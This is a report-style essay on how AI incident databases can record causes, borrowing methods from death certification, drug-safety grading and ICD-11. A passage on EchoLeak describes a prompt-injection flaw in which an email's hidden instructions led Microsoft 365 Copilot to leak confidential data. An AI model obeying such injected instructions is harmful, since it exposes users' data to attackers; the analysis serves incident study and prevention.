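The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) found that more than half of the errors in the pregnancy checkbox were on the certificates of women over 45. For women of 45 and over, it now ignores the box unless the written causes mention pregnancy. An AI incident database could usefully apply the same rule to the kinds of event where false ticks in its AI checkbox turn out to be common, accepting a tick only if the description names something the AI system did.

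### The tests now in use

In Atherton and McGregor's test, editors imagine the event without the AI system's "action, output, omission, or delegated authority". If this specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way, the system was not implicated. Otherwise it was implicated, even if it was not the only or main cause. This is a version of the legal but-for test.

A record in the AIID must describe an event in which the AI system was a cause. It must also have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source adequate to support the account. The causal condition excludes cases in which AI is only part of the setting. If a company's AI project leaks employee data through badly set access controls, the leak is out of scope because it could have happened to a payroll project too. Misuse is within scope. When a criminal clones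 a voice for a scam, the system does what it was built to do, but the scam as it happened needed the clone. If later reporting shows that a supposed deepfake was real footage, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it.

The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" covers cases where a human decision came between the AI system and the harm. The definition doesn't include a test for "leads to", so whoever applies it has to supply one.

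*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the European Commission put out for consultation in September 2025, explains when providers of high-risk AI systems (roughly, what this report calls developers) must report a serious incident. Under paragraph 13, what went wrong with the system counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened otherwise. A bracket adds two weaker versions, that the harm was reasonably likely not to have occurred or that this was more probable. These set different thresholds, since a 30% chance that a patient would have been fine might be "reasonably likely" but is not more probable than not. A provider who would rather not report has a reason to prefer the stricter reading.

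An AI system can be an indirect cause of harm even when a person makes the decision that leads to it. For example, if an AI system misreads a medical image and a doctor relies on that reading to choose the wrong treatment, the system is still a cause of the harm the patient suffers.

Paragraph 14 then narrows the duty. Causation should count only when people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and when the incident was not due to unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. This condition concerns who is responsible for the incident more than what caused it. If the clinic's booking chatbot counted as a high-risk system, its advice on insulin would easily satisfy paragraph 13. But the developer could argue under paragraph 14 that nobody expected a clinic to let a booking tool answer medical questions. The advice would still have caused the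 harm, but the incident might go unreported.

Excluding harm from unexpected uses may be a fair limit on a company's legal duty, since a company cannot answer for everything people do with its product. But the same limit would make a database meant for learning less useful, because unexpected uses are among the things other deployers most need to know about. A record can state in one field that the system was a cause and in another that the use was unexpected.

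| | AIID guide | OECD definition | EU draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to be linked to the harm | The system's action, output, omission or authority | Development, use or malfunction of the system | An incident or malfunction |
| Test for the link | Harm would probably not have happened in substantially the same way | None given | Harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened |
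| Human decision in between | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Misuse | Included | Included as "use" | Only if reasonably foreseeable |

The draft still has gaps where the Commission meant to insert examples. The EU has deferred its main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

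### One death in an inquest and in a database

Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, England, died by suicide after using ChatGPT. An inquest in Winchester considered his death in March 2026, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also lists his death.

According to the OECD entry *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice*, the death "directly followed the use of the AI system, establishing a causal link". Software wrote the entry, including this explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The page labels the text as AI-generated, with a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

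That does not follow. The same reasoning was behind England's first COVID-19 count, which treated a death after a positive test as a death from the virus. The explanation also mentions that the chatbot's safeguards did not keep harmful information from him. This is a better reason because it describes something the system did or failed to do, but it leaves out whether he would probably have lived otherwise, or whether the information affected what he did. The conclusion could still be correct, but the reasons given are too weak to show that.

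Coroners handle the same question differently. At an inquest in England, the coroner has to establish who died, and when, where and how, and may not frame the answer so that it appears to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. The coroner hears witnesses and can question them. The coroner can include something in the conclusion as a cause only if the evidence shows that it probably contributed to the death, not just that it came first. A coroner can therefore hear a good deal of evidence about a chatbot and still leave the chatbot out of the conclusion, which would mean only that the evidence didn't meet this standard.

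Neither record can replace the other. An inquest comes months after a death and covers one person, while the monitor can list an event within days of the first news report. An entry made that early should state that the person had used the system and that its causal role was unknown. After the inquest, an editor should add what the coroner found about the system, or note that the coroner made no finding about it. This is especially important for suicides, which usually have several causes that cannot be separated from a news story alone.

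### Where the but-for test struggles

Most AI incidents are easier than this because the system clearly caused the harm, as when a delivery robot runs over someone's foot. But three kinds of case come up often enough that editors should agree on how to treat them.

#### The information was available elsewhere

Suppose the clinic's chatbot company points out that several web forums also tell people to double a missed insulin dose. The company argues that the chatbot made no difference because the patient could have found the same bad advice in a minute.

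He could have found the advice on one of those forums, but that doesn't mean he would have. The but-for test depends on whether this patient, on this night, would have searched the web, landed on a forum rather than a hospital's page, and trusted a stranger enough to inject. Perhaps he would have if he had a habit of asking forums about his diabetes. He probably wouldn't have if he went to the clinic's own website because he wanted an answer from his clinic. An editor can look for evidence in what he had done before and what he said afterwards.

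The argument that the AI system was not a cause is stronger when the system saved somebody only a little effort. A fraudster who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a scam email would probably have sent it anyway, and a victim who never noticed the spelling would have lost the same money, so the chatbot was probably not a cause. If the fraudster phones a woman in her daughter's cloned voice, the fraudster had no other way to get that voice, so by the same test the AI system probably was a cause.

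#### Two causes were each enough

Suppose the pharmacy had also put a misprinted leaflet in the insulin box, telling patients to double a missed dose. The patient reads the leaflet, asks the chatbot, gets the same advice, and injects. Either source alone would have persuaded him, so he would have injected even if the other had been missing. Taken individually, neither passes the but-for test, so it seems that nothing caused the harm.

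That result is wrong. Legal theorists have proposed asking instead, in such cases, whether each factor was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient to produce the harm. The chatbot's advice, his trust in it and the insulin in his fridge form a sufficient set without the leaflet, and the advice is necessary because the other two conditions would not have produced the harm by themselves. The chatbot was therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the leaflet.

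If he had already injected when he opened the leaflet, the leaflet did not contribute to the harm. But an editor who applied the AIID's test literally might still conclude that the chatbot was not a cause, because the man would have read the leaflet an hour later and come to much the same harm. The EU's "concrete form" test handles this better, because an injection at eleven is a different event from one at midnight. Applied too strictly, though, it counts anything that shifted the harm by a minute as a cause. It is more sensible to look first at what he actually acted on, and to mention the backup cause only in a note.

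Duplicate causes may become common as organisations use several automated checks for the same decision. If a bank runs two credit-scoring systems and rejects any applicant whom either one flags, an applicant wrongly flagged by both would still have been rejected if only one had flagged them, so neither system is a but-for cause. The record should list both systems and state that either alone would have been enough to cause the rejection.

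#### The system failed to prevent the harm

Atherton and McGregor include omissions, such as a failed detection, among the ways a system can play a part in harm. Whether an omission made a difference depends on what we imagine happening instead, which can be hard to decide. Suppose a tool that screens chest scans misses a tumour, and the radiologist, trusting the tool, misses it too. If the hospital had never bought the tool, a tired radiologist might have missed the tumour anyway, in which case the tool made no difference. If the tool had worked, it would have flagged the tumour and the patient would have started treatment months earlier.

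The AIID guide supports both readings. Its short summary uses what would have happened "without the AI system" as the comparison, which suggests a hospital with no tool. In the fuller version, the editor removes the system's omission, which suggests a tool that worked. The EU draft removes the malfunction, so it also compares the event with a working tool. A working tool is the better comparison for a system whose job is to catch problems. If the comparison were with no tool, a useless safety device could never be a cause, because removing it changes nothing.

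A working system has to mean one that does what somebody could reasonably expect of it. Almost all software failed to warn the patient about his insulin, but only the chatbot he consulted belongs on the record. A fall alarm that stays silent during a fall has omitted something it was expected to do. Whether a general chatbot should have alerted someone when a user seemed to be in danger depends on what its developer promised and what people have come to expect, both of which change over time. This is partly a judgement about duty, so editors should write down which expectation they used.

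Investigators also have to consider whether the intervention would have worked. Even if the fall alarm had sounded, the harm might have been the same if the only nurse was two floors away with another patient. Coroners face the same question when an ambulance arrives late, because they have to consider whether the patient would have survived had it arrived on time.

### Contribution and degrees of certainty

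The but-for test allows only a yes or no, and many of these cases fall in between. English coroners use a less strict test. They need to find only that something probably made a more than trivial contribution to the death, not that the person would have lived without it. In 2022 a coroner found that online material had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had been suffering from depression. Recommendation algorithms had selected some of that material without her asking for it.

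The "more than minimal" test handles duplicate causes better than but-for does, since the leaflet and the chatbot both contributed more than minimally. It also suits harms that build up over months, where nobody can say which day or message was decisive. But it is much easier to pass, and a database that used it alone would include many cases where the system's role was real but small. Those cases look more like Part 2 of the death certificate than Part 1. An editor could use but-for to decide whether the AI system goes in the main chain, and "more than minimal" to decide whether it appears at all.

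People who monitor the side effects of medicines grade how strong the evidence is that a medicine caused an illness. They too receive reports of people who fell ill after taking a product, often with an illness that has other explanations. Many of them use the WHO-UMC scale, from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The right-hand column below shows a suggested adaptation for AI.

| Grade | Drug reaction | AI incident |
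|---|---|---|
| Certain | Timing fits, nothing else explains it, it eased when the drug stopped and, if necessary, returned when the patient took it again | Logs show the output and someone acting on it, nothing else explains the harm, and the same version gives the same output again |
| Probable | Timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, it eased when the drug stopped | Logs show the output and someone acting on it, and other explanations are unlikely |
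| Possible | Timing fits, but a disease or another drug could explain it | The person used the system beforehand, but something else could explain the harm |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations | The output came too late or had little to do with the harm |

There are two further grades, one for reports that need more data and one for reports that nobody can assess because the information is missing or contradictory. Many AI incident reports based on a single news story would belong in one of these grades, and putting them there is better than forcing a yes or a no. The Walker entry would rate no higher than "possible" if judged only on the reasoning in the OECD monitor's explanation.

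The scale measures confidence that the drug was a cause, but not how much the drug contributed. Someone can be certain that an AI system made a small contribution, or suspect without proof that it was decisive, so an incident record needs separate fields for confidence and size of contribution.

Stopping and restarting a drug has only a partial equivalent for AI. An investigator can safely ask the chatbot the patient's question again, but the answer may vary between runs, and the developer may have updated the model since. Even a perfect replay shows only whether the question produces the advice. The best evidence on whether the advice led to the injection is the ten-minute gap between them and the patient's own account of why he did it. With that evidence and no leaflet in the box, the clinic case would rate at least "probable".

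## Writing the chain of causes in specific terms

After deciding that an AI system was a cause, an editor writes down what led to what, in words specific enough for others to use. Doctors do the same on death certificates, and researchers who check the certificates against medical records find that doctors often make mistakes.

### How often doctors get the chain wrong

*Death Certification* (McGivern, 2018) describes a check of this kind in Vermont. The team drew 750 certificates at random and kept the 601 that met its criteria, all written by people other than medical examiners. Investigators summarised each patient's medical records. Two forensic pathologists who had not seen the original certificate then read the summary and agreed on a new certificate.

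About half of the original certificates (51%) had a major error, such as leaving out an important contributing condition, putting the underlying cause in Part 2 or naming the wrong underlying cause. Major errors were more common on certificates from hospitals (59%) than on those for deaths at home (39%), which is surprising because hospital doctors have more test results to go on. Perhaps hospital patients have more conditions to put in order, or perhaps their longer records give reviewers more grounds to disagree with the certificate.

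The underlying cause had a different code on the new certificate in 348 (60%) of the 580 cases where the team could compare codes. But only 169 of these changes would have moved the death to a different heading in the list that the United States uses to rank its leading causes of death. The pathologists' version is not definitive either, since they disagreed with each other about the underlying cause in 12% of cases.

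Woudenberg-van den Broek, Vuurens and colleagues (2025), in *Completing Death Certificates in Hospital Setting*, compared 507 certificates from three Dutch hospitals with the patients' files and found major discrepancies in 26.8%. They put the average in earlier studies at about 50%, but note that their own study looked only for major discrepancies. In 55 cases, or 11%, the doctor had given as the cause something that happens in every death, such as "no circulation" or "no breathing". In another 42, the file indicated a different disease from the one on the certificate.

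Another 16 were unnatural deaths that doctors had certified as natural. In one case, a patient fell, bled inside the skull and later died, and the doctor gave the cause as pneumonia. The death of the patient in WHO's example, who tripped on the carpet, would also have been certified as natural if the doctor had filled in only line (a).

Error rates depend heavily on what researchers count as an error, because a certificate can break several rules and still name the right disease. *The Final Diagnosis* covers 1,147 certificates from a teaching hospital in North India, of which 74.8% had major errors and only about 10% were correct in every respect. The doctor's cause of death conflicted with an autopsy in fewer than 10% of all the certificates, but a conflict could be found only for patients who had an autopsy.

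Errors on death certificates also tend to favor some causes over others, so they don't cancel out when the deaths are totaled. In Missouri, researchers chose hospitals with suspiciously high death rates for certain diseases and had trained reviewers read the files. According to *Using National Inpatient Death Rates as a Benchmark*, the reviewers judged an average of 45.8% of the certificates to be wrong, with too many deaths attributed to heart and kidney disease and too few to cancer.

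### Which mistakes matter most

These studies show how common errors are, but not how much each kind affects the statistics. Gamage, Adair and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of errors in medical certification*, tested this by making the errors on purpose. They took 1,592 American certificates without any errors of form, introduced ten common mistakes one at a time, and ran the results through Iris, the coding program. They then gave each mistake a weight of 1 − C, where C is the share of certificates that kept the same underlying cause, adjusted slightly for chance. A weight of 0 means that the mistake made no difference, and a weight of 1 means that it changed every answer. Eight of the ten can occur on any certificate:

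| Mistake introduced | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vague condition given as the underlying cause | 0.573 |
| Competing causes in Part 1 | 0.354 |
| Illegible entry | 0.334 |
| Underlying cause written in Part 2 | 0.187 |
| Time intervals wrong or missing | 0.186 |
| Contributing condition written in Part 1 | 0.118 |
| Causes in the wrong order | 0.082 |
| Several causes on one line | 0.074 |

Putting the causes in the wrong order did little harm, because the right disease was still on the form and the selection rules could usually find it. The rules could not find a disease that nobody wrote down, and the harm was greatest when the vague condition was the only entry. C for those certificates was just 0.138 in the sample built to resemble deaths in rich countries.

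The weights measure the harm a mistake does when someone makes it, so a minor mistake could still matter more overall if it is common enough. They also measure only whether the answer changed, not whether it was correct, and a certificate with no errors of form can still name the wrong disease.

Editors of AI incident records should attend to layout as well as specific terms. Layout matters more for them than for doctors, because no AI incident database has an equivalent of Iris, the software that codes causes of death, to correct for a chain written in the wrong order.

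### Vague causes and how statisticians repair them

A vague cause on a death certificate is an entry that cannot be an underlying cause or is not specific enough to guide prevention. Statisticians call the resulting codes "garbage codes". Some vague entries give the mechanism of dying, such as cardiac arrest or respiratory failure, and others give a real cause in too little detail, such as a cancer with no site. *Death registration and certification in Ghana* lists mechanisms and ill-defined conditions such as senility among the major errors when the doctor gives no specific cause for them.

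Garbage codes persist even where there is long experience of keeping records. Sweden's register has 2.5 million deaths for 1997 to 2023. *Regional and educational disparities in inaccurately coded deaths in Sweden, 1997-2023* (2026) reports that garbage codes made up more than 20% of underlying causes throughout that period, which amounts to at least half a million deaths.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths by cause for every country, redistributes the deaths assigned to these codes. It lists the codes that cannot be underlying causes, sets out which diseases could plausibly have been the underlying cause for each one, and divides the deaths among those diseases in proportions that can vary with age, sex and place. The proportions come from more detailed certificates, statistical models and sometimes expert judgement.

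In an invented example, 100 certificates for men in their seventies say only "heart failure". On fuller certificates for similar men, the heart failure came from coronary disease in 60% of cases, high blood pressure in 25% and a faulty valve in 15%. The researchers would move 60, 25 and 15 deaths to those headings. The table of deaths would probably be more accurate, but nobody would know which of the men had coronary disease. The researchers also have to assume that the men with vague certificates were like the others. They may not have been, since a doctor might write only "heart failure" because nobody had run the tests.

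Vague entries on death certificates can hide the scale of a problem, as they did with opioid overdoses. Many American certificates for overdose deaths used to list only an unspecified drug, so those deaths were not counted as opioid deaths even if an opioid had caused them. The economist Christopher Ruhm used the certificates that did name a drug to estimate which drugs were involved in the other deaths. His corrected national death rates for 2014 were 24% higher than the reported rate for opioids and 22% higher for heroin. The gap was especially large in Pennsylvania, where officials comparing their state with others would have underestimated its opioid problem.

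An incident record that lists only "a chatbot" as a cause is like a death certificate that lists only an unspecified drug. If half the records about a faulty model leave out its name, the model looks half as dangerous as it is, and the developers whose names are easiest to find look worse by comparison. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that every report give the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system.

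Redistribution would be hard to apply to AI incidents because it takes its proportions from a large stock of detailed records. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) found that most reports in the AIID have only the basic fields. Anyone who wants specific causes will therefore have to collect them when the record is written.

### "Hallucination", "AI error" and "human error"

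A language model "hallucinates" when it presents something false as fact. Listing "hallucination" as the cause of an incident is uninformative for much the same reason as listing "cardiac arrest" as the cause of a death. The heart stops in every death, and almost any incident in which a chatbot invents something could be attributed to hallucination. The word describes how the incident ended, but not why the model produced the falsehood or why somebody acted on it. "AI error" is even vaguer, because it would also cover a misread scan and a car that brakes for no reason.

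"Hallucination" is more informative than "no circulation" because it distinguishes invented material from other failures, such as a biased credit score, much as "respiratory failure" distinguishes some deaths from others. The editor can still use the word, provided they add a line underneath stating what the hallucination was due to.

In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell submitted a court filing that contained AI-generated errors. Recording the cause as "hallucination" would be accurate, but the only lesson would be that models should invent less, which doesn't help another law firm. An editor who knows only that AI-generated errors reached a court can still fill in four lines of a causal chain. The right-hand column lists the questions the editor should then try to answer.

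| Place on the form | Entry | To make it specific |
|---|---|---|
| Line (a) | Court received a filing with errors in it | What were the errors, and did anyone rely on them? |
| Line (b), "due to" | Errors stayed in the document until it was filed | Who checked it, against what, and how long did they have? |
| Line (c), "due to" | AI tool generated the errors | Which tool and version, and what had someone asked it to do? |
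| Line (d), "due to" | Somebody used the tool to prepare the document | Did the firm allow this use, and on what conditions? |

If nobody can answer one of these questions, the editor should write "unknown". This is more useful than a vague term because later readers can see that something is missing and may be able to supply it. Each line also suggests a different remedy. A firm could require someone to look up every citation (line b), choose a tool that links to its sources (line c) or restrict the tool to certain kinds of work (line d).

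"Human error" usually describes the last person who could have stopped the harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a case where that label would have been misleading. A testing company used voice recognition software to catch people who had sent someone else to take the English test for a British visa. The company declared a result invalid only if two staff members agreed. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, the staff declared more than half of them invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas.

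The staff did make errors, but they were checking a tool that flagged nearly everybody, and Hoffmann suggests they trusted its output too much and anchored their judgement to it. The chain therefore needs one line for the software's flags and another for the decision to keep using it despite a flag rate that should have caused alarm.

Hoffmann also cites American road safety investigators, who found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed control back less than a second before impact. "Human error" would be a poor description of a driver's failure to steer in that time.

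### What the existing schemes capture

Several groups have designed schemes for recording the causes of AI incidents in a standard way. The schemes differ mainly in which part of the causal chain they cover, and the clinic's chatbot is a convenient test case for each.

The *Goals, Methods, and Failures* scheme (GMF), one of the schemes the AIID hosts, covers the technical part. The annotator records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault caused the failure, marking each label as "known" or "potential". Annotators can also attach the text that supports a label. For the clinic, the annotator might record answering questions as the goal, a language model as the technology and insufficient training data as a potential cause. The entries would not include the clinic's decision to let a booking tool discuss medicines.

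A technical term can still be vague. GMF annotators attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", but Ezell and colleagues note that with better information, annotators might have traced such a fault to the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers. They also cite two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A scheme that doesn't record the surroundings might attribute both to "distribution shift" (conditions unlike the car's training data), although an engineer would need to fix something different in each case.

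Lists of technologies also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a list drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

The causal scheme from MIT's AI Risk Repository is at the opposite extreme. It has three short, easy questions: was the cause a human or an AI system, was it intentional, and did it come before or after deployment? The answers for the clinic case would probably be AI, unintentional and after deployment. A delivery robot running over somebody's foot would probably get the same answers. The scheme is quick to use, and MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies it to incidents, although it was designed for risks. But the clinic case had both a human cause, the clinic's decision, and an AI cause, the chatbot's advice, and an annotator who has to choose one answer leaves the other out.

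#### Six mechanisms and a sample of 200

Hoffmann sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Three of the six mechanisms are intentional:

- harm by design, where the developer built the system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude images
- misuse, where a user turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose
- attacks on AI systems.

Hoffmann's categories of unintentional harm are AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm, which happens when a system works as intended in the wrong setting. Starbucks, for example, used software to match staffing to expected customer numbers. The software worked, but employees ended up with unpredictable hours and pay. Integration harm is the most valuable addition, because such cases have no technical fault for GMF to record.

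To test the categories, Hoffmann applied them to a random sample of 200 incidents from the AIID. An incident could have more than one mechanism. The most common, AI failure, applied to 89 incidents. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders rarely know whether a criminal used an ordinary model or one built for crime. Hoffmann shows these 48 separately from the confirmed cases, and other databases would benefit from doing the same.

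Hoffmann takes the 89 cases as a sign that people deploy AI for tasks it cannot yet do reliably. That may be right, although the AIID depends on what journalists choose to report. The category is also very broad. It covers 45% of the sample and includes errors, malfunctions, worsening performance and biased output, so it is closer to "heart disease" than to a specific heart condition.

An incident's category depends on intentions that are hard to establish. Hoffmann assumed that a developer did not mean to do harm unless there was evidence otherwise. This is a reasonable default, but it raises the count of unintentional harms. The clinic case would certainly be an AI failure. It is debatable whether it was also integration harm, because a chatbot that tells a patient to double a dose of insulin is hardly working as intended.

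#### Schemes that put causes in order

The scheme in Ezell and colleagues is the closest to a death certificate, because it sets out which causes lead to which. It covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the surrounding software. Contextual factors come from the particular use, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden commands. Together these produce "cognitive errors", which are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term describes observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. Cognitive errors are nearest to the incident, so they belong on line (a) or just below it.

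Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The system factor was that Copilot's software didn't filter out the instructions or the leaked data. The contextual factor was the attacker's email, which was in an inbox that Copilot could read.

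They give two possibilities for the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have told them apart and obeyed the hidden commands anyway. Determining which happened would require logs that Microsoft has not published. Listing both possibilities is a good way to record the uncertainty, because each is specific and a developer could test for either.

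The scheme's weakness is that it hardly includes people. It has no category for the reviewer who did not check the court filing or the manager who set the deadline. Ezell and colleagues also accept that some factors could be either system or context, and advise analysts to use whichever category helps them find a fix. That makes sense for a single investigation, but counts will be inconsistent if investigators who prefer different fixes put the same factor in different categories.

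The OECD's proposed reporting form covers human causes more fully. Besides the choice between direct cause and contributing factor, it has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and reporters can describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system. Overreliance is a useful category and would fit the visa case. "Human error" is more of a problem because, like a box for cardiac arrest on a death certificate, it can be ticked without explaining what led to the event.

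| Scheme | What it captures well | What it loses | The clinic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF | Technical fault, and how sure the annotator is | Decisions about deployment | Insufficient training data (potential) |
| MIT | Human or AI, intent, timing | Everything after the first answer to each question | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| CSET | How harm arises, even when nothing malfunctions | Order of causes, and detail within "AI failure" | AI failure, perhaps integration harm |
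| Ezell and colleagues | Order of causes inside and around the system | People who checked or approved | Bad advice, from a tool allowed to answer too much |
| OECD | Overreliance and misuse by people | Order of causes, unless the reporter explains it | Contributing factor or direct cause, plus a description |

#### Would two people choose the same label?

A scheme is only useful for counting if different people apply it the same way. There seems to be little published evidence on this for AI incidents. One author annotated Hoffmann's sample, with no figure for how often a second reader agreed. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AIID assumes reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

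The Vermont pathologists disagreed in 12% of cases, even though they were specialists with summaries of the medical records and an agreed definition of what they were looking for. Editors who work from news stories will probably disagree more often. An AI incident database could measure how often with little effort. In the Dutch study, two researchers both scored a random sample of one in seven cases to see how well their interpretations matched, and a database could do the same every month.

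### Menus and free text

All of these schemes use a list of categories at some point. WHO has certifiers describe the causes of death in their own words, without such a list, and has coders assign the codes. On most AI incident forms, one person describes the causes and picks the categories at the same time.

When a form uses a menu to both describe and classify causes, a hospital manager can tick "human error" with little thought, whereas an empty line headed "due to" is harder to fill in so carelessly. People also tend to choose from the options listed, so if the form has no option for deployment decisions, few will appear in the statistics. Nobody can later recode the incident under a better scheme, because the form lacks the necessary detail.

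But doctors in Vermont used free text, and half of their certificates had major errors. McGivern suggests simplifying or standardising the wording of underlying causes, which is a step towards a menu, but also says that a certifier's aim is to explain why the person died, not to fit the text to the codes. Sidhu and colleagues expect that open questions without enough guidance will produce uninformative reports unless an investigation follows. A menu can also remind people of causes they would have forgotten, as the pregnancy checkbox did, though the checkbox also added false cases.

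A sensible compromise is to have the reporter write the chain in sentences first and a trained editor choose the categories later. If the last line is "hallucination" or "human error", the form could prompt the reporter for its cause, without suggesting one, and accept "unknown". The editor should attach the words that support each category, as GMF allows, so that a second editor can check the choice. Because this process takes two people's time, a small database may have to categorize only serious incidents, but it should still keep the reporters' sentences for the rest.

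### Separating harm, cause and mode

ICD-11 has another set of rules, for harm to living patients during treatment, that might suit AI incidents well. A coder records the harm, its cause and the mode, which is how the cause led to the harm. If a surgeon leaves gauze inside a patient and an infection follows, the operation is the cause and the forgotten gauze is the mode. The operation alone would be a vague cause, because most operations do not lead to this kind of harm.

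| | Forgotten gauze | The clinic's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Infection after surgery | Dangerously low blood sugar |
| Cause | Gynaecological operation | Chatbot, with its name and version |
| Mode | Object left in the body by accident | Wrong advice about a dose; tool used outside its purpose |

The mode can separate incidents that have the same harm and cause. For example, two patients may each have a severe allergic reaction to amoxicillin. ICD-11 has one mode for a patient with a known allergy that somebody should have checked for, and another for a patient who had no known allergy and received the drug correctly. An AI database could likewise separate a clinic that ignored the developer's warning against medical use from one that never received a warning.

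A coder can also record several modes for one harm. For an infected catheter, these might be a failure to keep it sterile, an error by the nurse and an excessive workload on the ward. "Operator error" alone would be a poor explanation, but it is less misleading when the workload is also recorded. ICD-11 has no specific code for workload, so the coder has to use one for "other specified" aspects of care. A list of modes for AI should have separate entries for staffing, deadlines and permissions, or coders will have to record them under "other" as well.

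These codes have no "due to" between them, so they do not show that the workload led to the nurse's error. They could supplement a written chain but not replace it. An editor might write the chain in sentences and then code the harm, cause and modes for searching and counting.

WHO also tells coders how to interpret the words that link two conditions in a patient's notes. "Due to", "caused by" and "arising from" are enough to record one condition as the cause of the other. "Associated with" is ambiguous, and "after", "with" and "following" show only that things happened together or in a certain order. If a patient develops pneumonia two days after an operation and the notes contain nothing more, the coder records the pneumonia and its timing but does not record the operation as the cause. Editors of AI incidents could read news reports in the same way. A headline that a man fell ill "after"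 asking a chatbot about his insulin would then be evidence only of timing.

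## Recording the circumstances and decisions behind the last event

A death certificate can list specific diseases in the right order and still leave out why the person was in danger. Doctors know most about what happened in the body, so they tend to record that and are less likely to mention a power cut, police restraint, or a hospital's mistake. Americans have argued over all three omissions and over how many of these deaths the certificates missed.

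### Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017. From late December the official death toll was 64. According to *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*, that count included only people whose documents listed the hurricane as a cause. In August 2018 the governor raised the toll to 2,975 (Axios, *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study*, 2018).

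The new figure comes from George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a study that the governor had commissioned. The researchers estimated the total number of missing deaths rather than trying to find them one by one. They used seven years of records to predict how many people would have died without the storm, and compared this with how many died. From September 2017 to February 2018, 16,608 people died, 2,975 more than the predicted 13,633. The margin of error for the difference is 2,658 to 3,290.

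The prediction depends on how many people were still on the island. The population fell by about 8% in those months as people left, and a smaller population should have had fewer deaths. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, the journal version of the study, gives an estimate of only 1,191 excess deaths on the assumption that nobody left. The higher figure is better because it accounts for the departures, but even the lower one is more than 18 times the first official toll.

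The university's team interviewed 26 people who certify or register deaths to find out why so few certificates mentioned the hurricane. By convention, a death counted as a hurricane death only if the storm caused it directly, through a collapsing building, flying debris or a flood. Most doctors had no formal training in completing certificates, and nobody had told them what to do after a disaster. Registry staff, who were used to about 75 deaths a day, saw the number rise while hardly any certificates mentioned the storm. They sent out CDC guidance that asked doctors to fill in the certificate's section on other contributing conditions. Several doctors thought this meant listing more of the patient's illnesses. Others were reluctant to name the hurricane because the link seemed subjective or because they worried about liability.

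Suppose a storm cuts off the power for a week, and a woman with lung disease dies because her home oxygen machine has stopped. Her doctor could truthfully write "respiratory failure due to chronic lung disease" without mentioning the storm. WHO's rules allow a storm to be the underlying cause, as in the example of the heart pump that stopped in a power cut, but a coder cannot select it if the doctor left it out.

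Routine quality checks would not have revealed the problem. Fewer than 0.1% of the certificates lacked the person's age or sex, and fewer than 1% gave a diagnosis implausible for that age or sex. The share with the least informative kind of garbage code rose from 20.1% to 23.6%. That increase was real, but it hardly suggested that thousands of deaths had the wrong explanation. An AI incident database could do equally well on such checks, with every field filled in, yet contain almost nothing about how organisations had used the systems.

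Nobody can say which deaths make up the 2,975. The university recommends separate terms for excess deaths, which are estimated statistically, and individual deaths that someone has confirmed were due to a hurricane. AI incident databases will rarely be able to estimate excess harm, because nobody knows how much harm to expect without AI. A hospital that has counted its medication errors for years might be able to do so for a new prescribing tool. In most other cases, statistics can't make up for circumstances that nobody recorded.

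### Deaths during restraint in Maryland

American death certificates also have a field for the "manner" of death, which can be natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Medical examiners, the officials who investigate unexpected deaths, classify a death as homicide if it resulted from another person's deliberate act, even if that person did not mean to kill. Their professional guide calls homicide a "neutral" term that does not imply a crime. It also tells them to apply a but-for test when somebody with a disease dies after an injury. If the person would not have died without the injury, the death is not natural, however ill they were.

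The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published an audit of how the state's medical examiners had applied these standards from 2003 to 2019. At the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who knelt on George Floyd's neck, the state's former chief medical examiner had testified that Floyd's manner of death was undetermined. More than 450 medical experts then signed a letter asking for a review of the medical examiners' work.

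The audit team searched more than 1,300 deaths in custody and selected 87 that were unexpected and happened during or soon after restraint, usually by police. Twelve outside forensic pathologists reviewed the files, three to each case. At first they did not know the dead person's race, and they learned the office's conclusions only after giving their own. If the three disagreed, they met and tried to reach a consensus.

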